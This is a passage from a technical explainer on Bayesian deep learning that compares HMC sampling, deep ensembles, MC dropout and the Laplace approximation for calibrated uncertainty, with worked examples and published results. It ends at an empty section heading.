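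One choice is how many modes, or peaks, of the posterior to cover. Each mode is a group of similar weight settings that fit the data well. The Laplace approximation covers the area around one mode, and MC dropout also varies a single trained network, while a deep ensemble takes one point from each of several modes. The number of modes matters only if they make different predictions. Renumbering a network's hidden units, for example, gives a new mode with exactly the same outputs. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, however, two modes can give the concepts different meanings.

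Once an ensemble covers enough modes, modelling the local variation around each one seems to add little. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on images, text and molecules with ensembles of up to 20 networks. For a single network, adding local variation improved the predicted probabilities in nearly every case. In ensembles of 10 or 20, however, plain networks ranked best on average for both log loss and ECE. Local variation helped slightly on unfamiliar inputs but often worsened results on familiar ones.

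Using an approximation also requires choosing which weights to vary and which prior to use. Varying only the last layer's weights takes much less computation. Even a method with no stated prior can imply one. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) shows that a deep ensemble is an exact Bayesian average under a prior that is learned from the data and puts all its probability on a few isolated points. A conventional Bayesian would object that a prior should not depend on the data used to update it.

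### Sampling the posterior at great cost

An approximate method can fail because of the approximation or because of the posterior itself. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two causes by sampling the posterior as accurately as they could, regardless of how much computation it took.

They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape that is lower where the posterior density is higher. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for errors in the simulated path. The rule uses only ratios of posterior densities, so the denominator, which is infeasible to compute, cancels. If the algorithm runs long enough, the particle visits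 each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

Every small step needs the gradient over the whole training set, and each sample took about 70,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, the run used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training, spread over 512 specialised processors. It produced 720 networks. Izmailov and colleagues compared the average of these networks' predictions with the predictions of one ordinary network and of an ensemble of 50.

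| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |

On ordinary images, averaging with HMC gave the best accuracy and log loss, and it was slightly better than the deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. The single network was very overconfident. HMC was underconfident, and the ensemble's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues also saw signs that individual HMC samples were highly overconfident, sometimes with a probability near 1 in one sample and near 0 in another for the same image. Averaging can turn such predictions into moderate ones.

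The accuracy gain is smaller than it looks. None of the three methods used data augmentation, which is hard to reconcile with a Bayesian likelihood. Other researchers trained a similar single network with augmentation on the full dataset and reached 92.2% accuracy, using a tiny fraction of the compute.

HMC also only approximates the posterior. Separate runs agreed closely on most predictions but had not converged to the same distribution over the weights, and Jordahn and colleagues note that later researchers doubted whether the runs had explored the whole posterior. With a fixed amount of computation, two or three runs did only slightly better than one. A single run found networks with varied predictions without jumping between isolated peaks, so describing the posterior as a set of separate modes is somewhat too simple.

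### Why a more faithful posterior can fail under shift

On corrupted images, HMC did no better than one ordinary network and much worse than the ensemble. It fell furthest behind on certain types of distortion. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of this to weights that the training data do not determine. In the standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. A weight attached to such a pixel has no effect on the likelihood, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network therefore has a random weight there, whereas ordinary training with weight decay pushes that weight to zero.

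The random weights do no harm until a test image has bright pixels at its border. If 100 border pixels change from 0 to 1 and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, each unit in the first layer receives a random shift with a standard deviation of 1. The later layers were not trained on such shifts. A deep ensemble avoids this problem because weight decay has set the weights on border pixels near zero in all its members.

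The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is zero throughout the training data, not just with black corners. In one test, a Bayesian network was no better than random guessing on brightened or foggy digits, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

The prior causes this failure, so a more exact posterior would only reproduce it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues improved robustness with a prior that keeps weights small in directions in which the training inputs barely vary. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) instead let the prior depend on the new inputs, so that uncertainty rises for those far from the training data. They report much better uncertainty estimates under shift. Neither method is a general solution. According to *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification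 under distribution shift* (2026), it is still unsettled whether approximate averaging reliably helps under shift.

### Cheaper sampling

Sampling takes far less computation than it did in 2021, because newer algorithms start from trained networks and use small batches of data instead of the whole training set. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) sampled a network with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 90.0% with a deep ensemble to 91.4% with sampling, and log loss fell from 0.303 to 0.260. On a vision transformer with 22 million weights, accuracy barely changed, but log loss fell from 0.99 to 0.77.

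The gain depends heavily on the task. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) applied the same sampler to ensembles on 30 tabular datasets, where it improved the log score by only 0.07% to 0.42%. An extensive search found no settings that moved another sampler away from its starting point without making predictions worse.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that sampling is ready to replace cruder approximations because it now takes about as long as the initial training. They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in a large network. Prediction can also take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network, because each new input has to pass through every sampled network.

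### The cold posterior effect

A more basic challenge came from Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*. They found that the posterior gave worse predictions than a single ordinary network, and that deliberately distorting it gave better ones. The distortion uses a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

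This temperature changes how much each network counts in the average, unlike temperature scaling, which changes one network's logits. Bayes' rule corresponds to $T = 1$. A lower value makes the posterior "cold", concentrating it on the networks that already had the highest density. If two networks have posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 changes them to 0.98 and 0.02. The effect is like counting every training example ten times and narrowing the prior to match.

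For an image network on CIFAR-10, accuracy, log loss, the Brier score and ECE all improved at low temperatures. A network that classified film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Many earlier papers had also used cold posteriors, in at least one case because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at $T = 1$.

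Inaccurate sampling did not seem to explain the cold posterior effect. On small artificial problems where $T = 1$ had to be best, the sampler agreed with HMC and showed no such effect, and changing the batch size on the real tasks did not remove it. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because a typical network drawn from it assigned almost all images to the same few classes, whatever they showed. But widening or narrowing the prior did not remove the effect either.

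Data augmentation is another possible explanation. Flipped and shifted copies of an image add information that the likelihood does not count, so counting the data more than once may be reasonable. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reran the image experiment without augmentation, the effect disappeared, and they concluded that it was largely an artefact of augmentation. Augmentation can't explain the film-review result, because that experiment didn't use it. HMC gave the best accuracy and log loss on the reviews at $T = 1$, but with a much narrower prior than Wenzel and colleagues had used, so the prior may account for some of the difference.

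Curated labels offer a similar explanation. If a dataset keeps only images that three people labeled the same way, each label counts as three observations, and the correct likelihood is the usual one cubed. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation accounts for only part of the effect. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) could produce the effect with curation, augmentation or a poor prior alone, so looking for a single cause seems misguided. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), all these cases involve underfitting, and cooling helps only if the average at $T = 1$ gives too much weight to networks that fit the data poorly.

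Recent work again points to the approximation as a possible cause of the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven methods, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$ on three image datasets. Even without data augmentation, the effect was strong for mean-field methods, which give each weight its own independent bell curve. It was mixed for the Laplace approximation and weak for groups of networks trained to keep their weights apart. Changing the family of prior made little difference. The study tuned each method only lightly and did not test more elaborate priors, so it does not rule out the prior as a cause in general.

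*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) explains why mean-field methods benefit from cooling. Suppose a linear model has two inputs that both equal 1 in all 100 training examples. The data then closely determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. With a standard normal prior on each weight and a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior variance of the sum is 2/201. A mean-field approximation cannot represent one weight rising as the other falls, so its variance for the sum is 2/101, about twice as large. With 1,000 such inputs, it would be about 990 times too large. Predictions on data like the training examples depend on this sum, so they become too uncertain. Cooling brings them closer to those of the exact posterior. Odgers and colleagues proved the general result only for linear regression,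 though their experiments on real regression tasks agree with it.

### What a perfect approximation would give

A perfect approximation would lower confidence wherever plausible networks disagreed, and it would give the best possible predictions on average if the real data came from a network drawn from the prior and the likelihood described the labels correctly. Neither condition holds for the usual priors and curated image collections, so a closer approximation can make predictions worse, as it did on the corrupted images.

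Even if both conditions held, ECE need not be zero. Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, points out that only one of the plausible models generates the data, while the prediction averages over all of them. Suppose the three networks that gave "7" probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10 are equally plausible and give the same probabilities for a large group of test images. The averaged confidence is 0.69. If one of the first two networks is the true one, 99% of these images are 7s, and the correct Bayesian prediction is underconfident by 0.30. If the third is true, only 10% are 7s, and the same prediction is overconfident by 0.59. The confidence of 0.69 is right only as an average over the three possibilities. More labelled images of this kind would soon show which network is correct, but a better approximation of the posterior alone could not.

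## MC dropout

MC dropout uses a single trained network to approximate the average over plausible networks. It is easy to add because it reuses dropout, which developers already apply during training to prevent overfitting. Its weakness is that the spread of its predictions depends on the dropout rate, which developers often choose by hand.

### Dropout in training

During training, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate. It picks a new random set of units for every example on every pass, and multiplies the remaining units' outputs by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the layer's total output the same on average. With $p = 0.5$, a layer whose four units output 2, 1, 3 and 2 might pass on 4, 0, 6 and 0. Later layers can't depend on any one unit, so training spreads the useful information over many units.

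Developers normally turn dropout off after training and make each prediction in one pass with all the units.

### Leaving dropout on

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and sampling many predictions, hence "MC" for Monte Carlo:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay.
2. For a new input, draw a random mask (the set of units to switch off), run the network and convert its logits into probabilities.
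3. Repeat this $T$ times, with a fresh mask each time.
4. Average the $T$ sets of probabilities. The highest average is the confidence, and the disagreement between passes, measured for example by mutual information, is the estimate of model uncertainty.

Suppose three passes through a two-class network give logit gaps of 4, 1 and −1. The probabilities of the first class are 0.98, 0.73 and 0.27, which average 0.66. A single pass with the mean gap of 1.33 would give 0.79.

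Gal and Ghahramani tried this on a digit classifier by rotating a picture of a 1 in twelve steps. The predicted class changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For some of the middle images, one class's probability ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across 100 passes, so a high probability from any one pass was weak evidence for that class.

They used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots, but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. If a probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 across passes, its average has a standard error of about 0.09 after 10 passes and 0.03 after 100. Their dropout rates ranged from 0.005 for small networks with 50 hidden units to 0.5 for the digit classifier.

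Training takes about as much computation as for any network with dropout, although dropout can slow convergence. Prediction takes $T$ times as much computation as a single pass. The passes can run in parallel, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that small devices may not have the capacity for this, which makes MC dropout clearly slower than a single pass. If dropout acts only on the last layer's input, the earlier layers run just once and the extra computation is small.

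### The Bayesian reading

Gal and Ghahramani justified the method as a form of variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions $q(w)$. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(q/\text{posterior})$ over weights drawn from $q$. Nobody can compute this directly, but minimising it is equivalent to minimising

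$$-\int q(w)\,\ln p(D \mid w)\,dw \;+\; \text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr),$$

which does not contain the intractable denominator of Bayes' rule. The integral term is the total training log loss, averaged over networks drawn from $q$. The KL term penalises a $q$ that strays far from the prior.

For dropout, $q$ switches units on and off. If $m_k$ is the list of weights leading out of unit $k$, a network drawn from $q$ has

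$$w_k = m_k \text{ with probability } 1-p, \qquad w_k = 0 \text{ with probability } p,$$

independently for each unit. Drawing one mask per training example and computing the log loss gives an unbiased estimate of the integral term, and this is what dropout training already does. The KL term comes out approximately as weight decay. With $N$ training examples and a prior standard deviation of $s$ for each weight, the two objectives match for a classifier if the weight decay is

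$$\lambda = \frac{1-p}{2Ns^2}.$$

For instance, with 50,000 examples and a dropout rate of 0.5, a weight decay of 0.0005 implies a prior standard deviation of 0.1. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy is therefore choosing a prior, perhaps without knowing it.

This derivation requires a Gaussian prior, many units in each layer, and dropout before every layer of weights, including the first. Gal and Ghahramani's digit classifier used dropout only before its last layer, so averaging its predictions left out uncertainty about the earlier weights.

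The derivation also has to treat the two possible values of $w_k$ as extremely narrow bell curves, because the KL divergence between exact points and a continuous prior is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani suggest a width as small as $10^{-33}$, which a computer cannot distinguish from zero. The term that would have been infinite then becomes a large constant. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani later concluded in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the mismatch between $q$ and the true posterior leaves the objective ill-defined.

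### The dropout rate sets the spread

A one-layer model makes the role of the rate easy to calculate. Suppose it predicts a number by adding up the outputs of 100 units, each multiplied by a weight. Every unit outputs 1 on every training example, and the targets average 10, with a noise variance of 1. Apart from a constant for the noise, the squared error averaged over masks is

$$\Bigl(10 - \sum_k w_k\Bigr)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k w_k^2,$$

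where the last term is the variance that the masks add to the prediction. The minimum has all the weights equal to $10/(100 + c)$, with $c = p/(1-p)$.

| Dropout rate | Mean prediction | Standard deviation between masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.99 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 9.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 9.90 | 0.99 |

All three versions fit the data to within 1%, but the highest dropout rate gives three times the spread of the lowest. None of these figures depends on the number of training examples. By contrast, with a standard normal prior on each weight, the exact posterior would give the prediction a standard deviation of 0.32 after 10 examples and 0.03 after 1,000.

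Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any network with a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty on the weights, repeating the whole dataset any number of times leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. Osband first raised the objection in 2016. If weight decay instead falls as $N$ grows, as one might argue it should, more data slightly increase the spread in the one-layer model, because weaker weight decay allows larger weights. Using more units reduces the spread, to 0.10 with 10,000 units at a dropout rate of 0.5, even though adding units provides no evidence about what is being predicted.

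Deep networks may be less sensitive to the dropout rate. When Gal and Ghahramani fitted about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the predictions of networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different spreads but were almost indistinguishable by the end of training. But this was one small regression task, and the networks used tanh units, not ReLUs.

### Learning the rate from the data

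Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a flaw, and let training adjust it. The KL term contains a part that depends only on the rate, which developers can ignore as long as the rate is fixed. For a layer with $K$ units, its contribution to the average loss per example is

$$-\frac{K}{N}H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This entropy term pulls the dropout rate towards 0.5, where $H$ is largest, while the log loss usually pulls it down because random masks make the predictions worse. As $N$ grows, the entropy term has less influence and the rate can fall.

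Gradient descent can't adjust $p$ through a switch that is either on or off, because a tiny change in $p$ usually leaves the mask the same. Concrete dropout therefore uses a soft switch. It draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and switches the unit off by the fraction

$$\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where the sigmoid function is $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $t$ is a small constant such as 0.1. With $p = 0.2$, a draw of 0.9 gives 0.9997 and a draw of 0.5 gives 0.000001, so the unit is almost fully off or on, but the fraction still changes smoothly with $p$.

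On artificial data, the learned dropout rates in a network with three layers of 1,024 units fell from near 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew, while those in later layers changed much less.

A shrinking spread need not shrink at the right speed. In the one-layer model, the best rate approximately satisfies $\frac{1}{2(1-p)^2} = \frac{100}{N}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which gives the following results:

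| Training examples | Learned rate | Spread with that rate | Spread of the exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | below $10^{-20}$ | below $10^{-10}$ | 0.01 |

The spread is six times too large with 100 examples and practically zero with 10,000. This agrees with Osband and colleagues, who concluded that concrete dropout improves the approximation in the long run but doesn't guarantee how fast the approximation converges or how close it is to exact inference.

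### Many masks, one network

Gal and Ghahramani describe their approximate posterior as highly multimodal, because each mask puts a separate spike of probability on one setting of the weights. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, argue that these spikes are an artefact. After training, each spike sits at the trained weights with some of them set to zero. In their one-layer test model with 10 weights, dropout produced $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ spikes, although the exact posterior was a single bell curve.

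The spikes therefore differ from the modes of the true posterior. All the masked networks share one set of trained weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that only methods that train several full networks benefit from different modes. Ray and Srivastava cite work from 2019 that attributed MC dropout's poor calibration to too little variety among the masked networks and tried to increase that variety by switching off whole channels or layers.

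Le Folgoc and colleagues call MC dropout "essentially non-Bayesian". One of their reasons is that none of the 1,024 networks was exactly the true one, so the true network had a probability of zero. This is a fairly minor problem, because good predictions need only networks close to the true one, and a deep ensemble also consists of a few isolated points. Their objection to the dropout rate is more serious. A rate of 0 gives the ordinary network and a rate of 1 sets every weight to zero. In practice, the user chooses a rate in between, often to improve accuracy.

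They suggest reading dropout as a different model, in which every weight has its own on-off switch and the prior sets how often the switches are on. MC dropout then samples the switches from this prior without updating it on the data, which would explain why the spread does not shrink. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) also treats the noise as part of the prior. It shows that multiplying weights that have a Gaussian prior by random noise is the same as giving them a prior that mixes Gaussians of different widths.

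A practical way to set the dropout rate is to choose the one that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data, as researchers building on Gal and Ghahramani's work have often done. Like temperature scaling, this calibrates the probabilities on data similar to the held-out set but doesn't guarantee calibration on other inputs.

### Gaps between clusters of data

Another objection holds whatever the rate. If the training data form two separate clusters, a good method should be less certain in the gap between them. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that MC dropout cannot do this in a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer, if dropout leaves the inputs alone. The variance of the output, or of each logit in a classifier, is

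$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \text{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the signal into hidden unit $i$, an affine function of the input. Each squared term is convex, meaning that it curves upward, and so is their sum. The variance at any point between two inputs can therefore never exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs. For example, two hidden units $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ whose output weights have a variance of 1 give a total variance of $x^2$, apart from the constant. That is 4 at clusters around −2 and 2, and 0 halfway between them.

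Changing the prior, the weight decay or the optimiser cannot remove this limit. The exact posterior does not have it. In a test with two clusters of data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave much more uncertainty in the gap between them, whereas MC dropout was as confident there as at the data.

With two hidden layers, some setting of the weights can produce almost any pattern of mean and variance, again provided that dropout isn't applied to the inputs. But Foong and colleagues found that deeper networks could still be similarly overconfident after training. If dropout is also applied to the inputs, as the Bayesian derivation requires, then a network of any depth can't have small variance at both of two points where its mean predictions differ greatly. Their experiments used small datasets with few input dimensions, where it is clear which points lie between others. It is less certain how much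 the problem matters for photographs.

### Networks trained without dropout

Developers now train many networks with little or no dropout, and switching it on only for prediction is risky. In the one-layer model, ordinary training makes the 100 weights add up to 10 but doesn't determine their individual values. If they are equal, a dropout rate of 0.1 gives a spread of 0.33. If one weight is 10 and the rest are zero, the spread is 3.3, and a tenth of the passes predict 0. Training with dropout pushes the weights toward equal values. Without it, the spread may depend on how training happened to set them.

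The usual solution is to add dropout layers and train again. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a convolutional network with dropout after every batch normalisation layer. Accuracy was highest at dropout rates between 8% and 18%, and the researchers chose 12.5% because it gave the best accuracy. Le Folgoc and colleagues criticise choosing the rate this way.

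Transformers can use concrete dropout. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, added 25 concrete dropout layers to a transformer that predicts how a car's bumper beam deforms, and trained it from scratch. The dropout rates all started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143, with the highest mostly in the layers that bring in information about the beam's shape. Each prediction took 50 forward passes. Chavare calls the method free of hyperparameters, but the entropy term's weight of 0.001 is a hyperparameter chosen by hand.

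Retraining is a much bigger obstacle for a large pretrained model. A developer can instead add dropout before a new last layer and train only that layer. This takes little compute but leaves out uncertainty about everything the model learned earlier. The spread of each logit then depends on the squares of the final features, so it will be small for an unfamiliar input that activates those features only weakly.

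## The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation turns a trained network into a distribution over networks, so it needs neither dropout layers nor retraining. It measures how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights and treats nearby weights as plausible if they give almost the same loss. The version that needs the least computation varies only the last layer and barely slows prediction. With two classes, it keeps confidence below a fixed limit far from the training data, which temperature scaling cannot do. How much it lowers confidence depends heavily on a prior that the developer must tune.

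### A bell curve around the trained weights

The method has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, with weight decay. The trained weights $\hat{w}$ sit at a minimum of the total loss $L$ (training log loss plus penalty), which is a peak of the posterior.
2. Compute the curvature of $L$ at $\hat{w}$. This is the Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight.
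3. Use the inverse of $H$ as the covariance of a Gaussian centred on $\hat{w}$.
4. For a new input, average the predictions over this Gaussian.

At a minimum the slope is zero, so close to it the loss is approximately quadratic:

$$L(w) \approx L(\hat{w}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\hat{w})^\top H\,(w-\hat{w}).$$

The posterior density is proportional to $e^{-L}$, so a quadratic approximation to $L$ gives a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. A flatter minimum gives a wider Gaussian. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

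In the one-layer model used to test dropout, the loss is quadratic, so the Laplace approximation gives the exact posterior. The posterior's spread shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the spread from dropout at a fixed rate. A deep network's loss is not quadratic, so the approximation can be poor away from the minimum.

### Affordable substitutes for the Hessian

A network with 2.75 million weights takes up 11 megabytes, but its Hessian has 7.6 trillion entries and would need about 30 terabytes. The time to invert the Hessian grows with the cube of the number of weights. Because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, the exact Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply an impossible negative variance.

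Most current versions therefore start from the generalised Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix:

$$H \approx \sum_n J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n + \lambda I.$$

Here $J_n$ contains the derivative of each logit for training example $n$ with respect to each weight, and $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the log loss with respect to the logits. With two classes and one logit, $\Lambda_n$ is $p(1-p)$. The prior precision $\lambda$ is one divided by the prior variance of each weight. The GGN matrix leaves out the network's own second derivatives, and its curvature is never negative.

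It is still as large as the Hessian, so developers simplify it further. The diagonal form keeps one number per weight and ignores correlations between weights. In the earlier example, where two inputs both equal 1 in all 100 training examples, the diagonal form overstates the variance of the weights' sum, as mean-field methods do, and understates the variance of their difference by a factor of 101.

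Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) ignores correlations between layers but keeps some within each layer. It describes a layer by two matrices, one for the signals entering it and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices together have 2 million entries instead of a trillion.

The most drastic simplification fixes every layer except the last. A last layer with 512 features and 10 classes has 5,120 weights, so even the full GGN matrix has only 26 million entries. The logits are linear in these weights, so the GGN matrix equals the Hessian of the loss for that layer.

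In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) compared the three matrix forms on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. Log loss was 0.302 with the diagonal form, 0.282 with KFAC and 0.285 with the full GGN matrix, which took twice as long to make predictions. They conclude that KFAC is a good compromise. But the full matrix was better at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 88% against 84% for KFAC and 83% for the diagonal form, so the correlations that the other two forms leave out matter for that purpose.

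### Why sampling the weights can fail

Averaging over the Gaussian in the obvious way, by drawing sets of weights and running the network with each, can ruin the predictions. In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) traced the problem to samples that lie outside the true posterior.

One of their examples is a two-class model with the logit $5\tanh(wx+b)$, fitted to data in which the class changes from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. The true posterior contains only positive values of $w$. The Gaussian is symmetric, so it also includes some negative values, which reverse the predictions.

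Their solution is to replace the network by its linear approximation around the trained weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w) = f(x,\hat{w}) + J(x)(w-\hat{w}).$$

The linearised model is linear in the weights but not in the input, so it can still represent complicated class boundaries. Suppose $\hat{w} = 2$, $b = 0$ and $x = 1$, and a posterior sample has $w = -1$. The original model's logit drops from 4.8 to −3.8, and the probability of class 1 drops from 0.99 to 0.02. The linearised logit drops only to 3.8, which gives a probability of 0.98.

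Immer and colleagues argue that linearisation is also the consistent choice. The GGN matrix is the exact curvature of the linearised model, so anyone who uses the matrix has already switched models and should predict with the new one. Their results on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, were:

| Predictions from | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 79% |
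| Sampled weights, KFAC | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 69% |
| Linearised network, KFAC | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 84% |
| Linearised network, full covariance from 3,200 training images | 81.0% | 0.555 | 0.017 | 82% |

Linearisation restored the accuracy, but with KFAC, calibration was slightly worse than in the trained network. Only the last version was well calibrated, which Immer and colleagues attribute to its full covariance. ECE is also a poor guide to how bad the sampled weights were, since their ECE was nearly as good as the linearised network's even though their accuracy was 22%.

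Immer and colleagues also cite earlier regression experiments in which linearised predictions matched or beat methods such as mean-field approximations and gave better uncertainty estimates in the gaps between clusters of training data.

### A temperature for each input

In a linearised network, a Gaussian over the weights gives a Gaussian over the logits. For two classes, let the logit have mean $m$ and variance $v = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights. The averaged probability is then approximately

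$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

The formula comes from replacing the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve $\Phi(a\sqrt{\pi/8})$, which has the same slope at zero. The average of that curve over a Gaussian has an exact expression, and converting it back to a sigmoid gives the formula, so developers don't need to sample.

The square root acts as a temperature that varies by input. With a mean logit of 4, the trained network's confidence is 0.98. A variance of 4 gives a temperature of 1.6 and a confidence of 0.92, while a variance of 16 gives a temperature of 2.7 and a confidence of 0.81. The logit keeps its sign, so with two classes the predicted class doesn't change.

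### The limit on confidence far from the data

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses this formula to show what happens as an input moves away from the training data. Suppose we multiply the input by a factor $d$. For large enough $d$, a ReLU network is affine along this path, so its last-layer features $\phi$ grow in proportion to $d$, apart from constants. The mean logit is $\mu \cdot \phi$, where $\mu$ holds the trained last-layer weights, so it also grows like $d$. The variance, $\phi^\top \Sigma \phi$, is quadratic in the features, so it grows like $d^2$.

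Writing the mean as $m_1 d$ and the variance as $v_1 d^2$ gives

$$\frac{m_1 d}{\sqrt{1+\pi v_1 d^2/8}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{\pi v_1/8}}.$$

The numerator and denominator now grow at the same rate, so confidence levels off below 1. For a mean logit of 4 at $d = 1$, the results are:

| Scale $d$ | Trained network | Laplace, $v_1 = 4$ | Laplace, $v_1 = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
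| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Confidence still rises slightly with distance from the training data. The Laplace approximation limits it but does not lower it to 0.5, the correct confidence for an input about which the training data provides no information.

The limit varies with the direction of the input, but Kristiadi and colleagues also derived a bound that covers every direction. The mean logit is at most $\|\mu\|\,\|\phi\|$ and the variance is at least $\lambda_{\min}\|\phi\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the Gaussian in any direction. The limiting confidence is therefore at most

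$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right).$$

Any Gaussian with some variance in every direction satisfies this bound, even if it matches the posterior poorly. Placing the Gaussian over only the last layer's weights is enough, which explains the "just a bit" in the title. But the guarantee can be very weak. If $\|\mu\| = 2$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, the bound differs from 1 only in the fourteenth decimal place.

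Kristiadi and colleagues tested a network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 on random noise multiplied by 100. The network was 98.9% confident on the noise, and the last-layer Laplace approximation reduced this to 50.6%. It also reduced average confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. The approximation doesn't change the predicted classes, so a network that was right on more than 76.4% of these images would now be underconfident.

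The proof covers only two classes. With more classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, average confidence was as follows:

| Training data | Trained network | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers (KFAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer version failed on scaled noise for the digit network, with an AUROC of 10%, although Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that all the Laplace versions performed well on this test. The gains on real images were modest. For the CIFAR-10 network, confidence on house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%, and temperature scaling alone reached 96.1%.

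### Bringing confidence down to uniform

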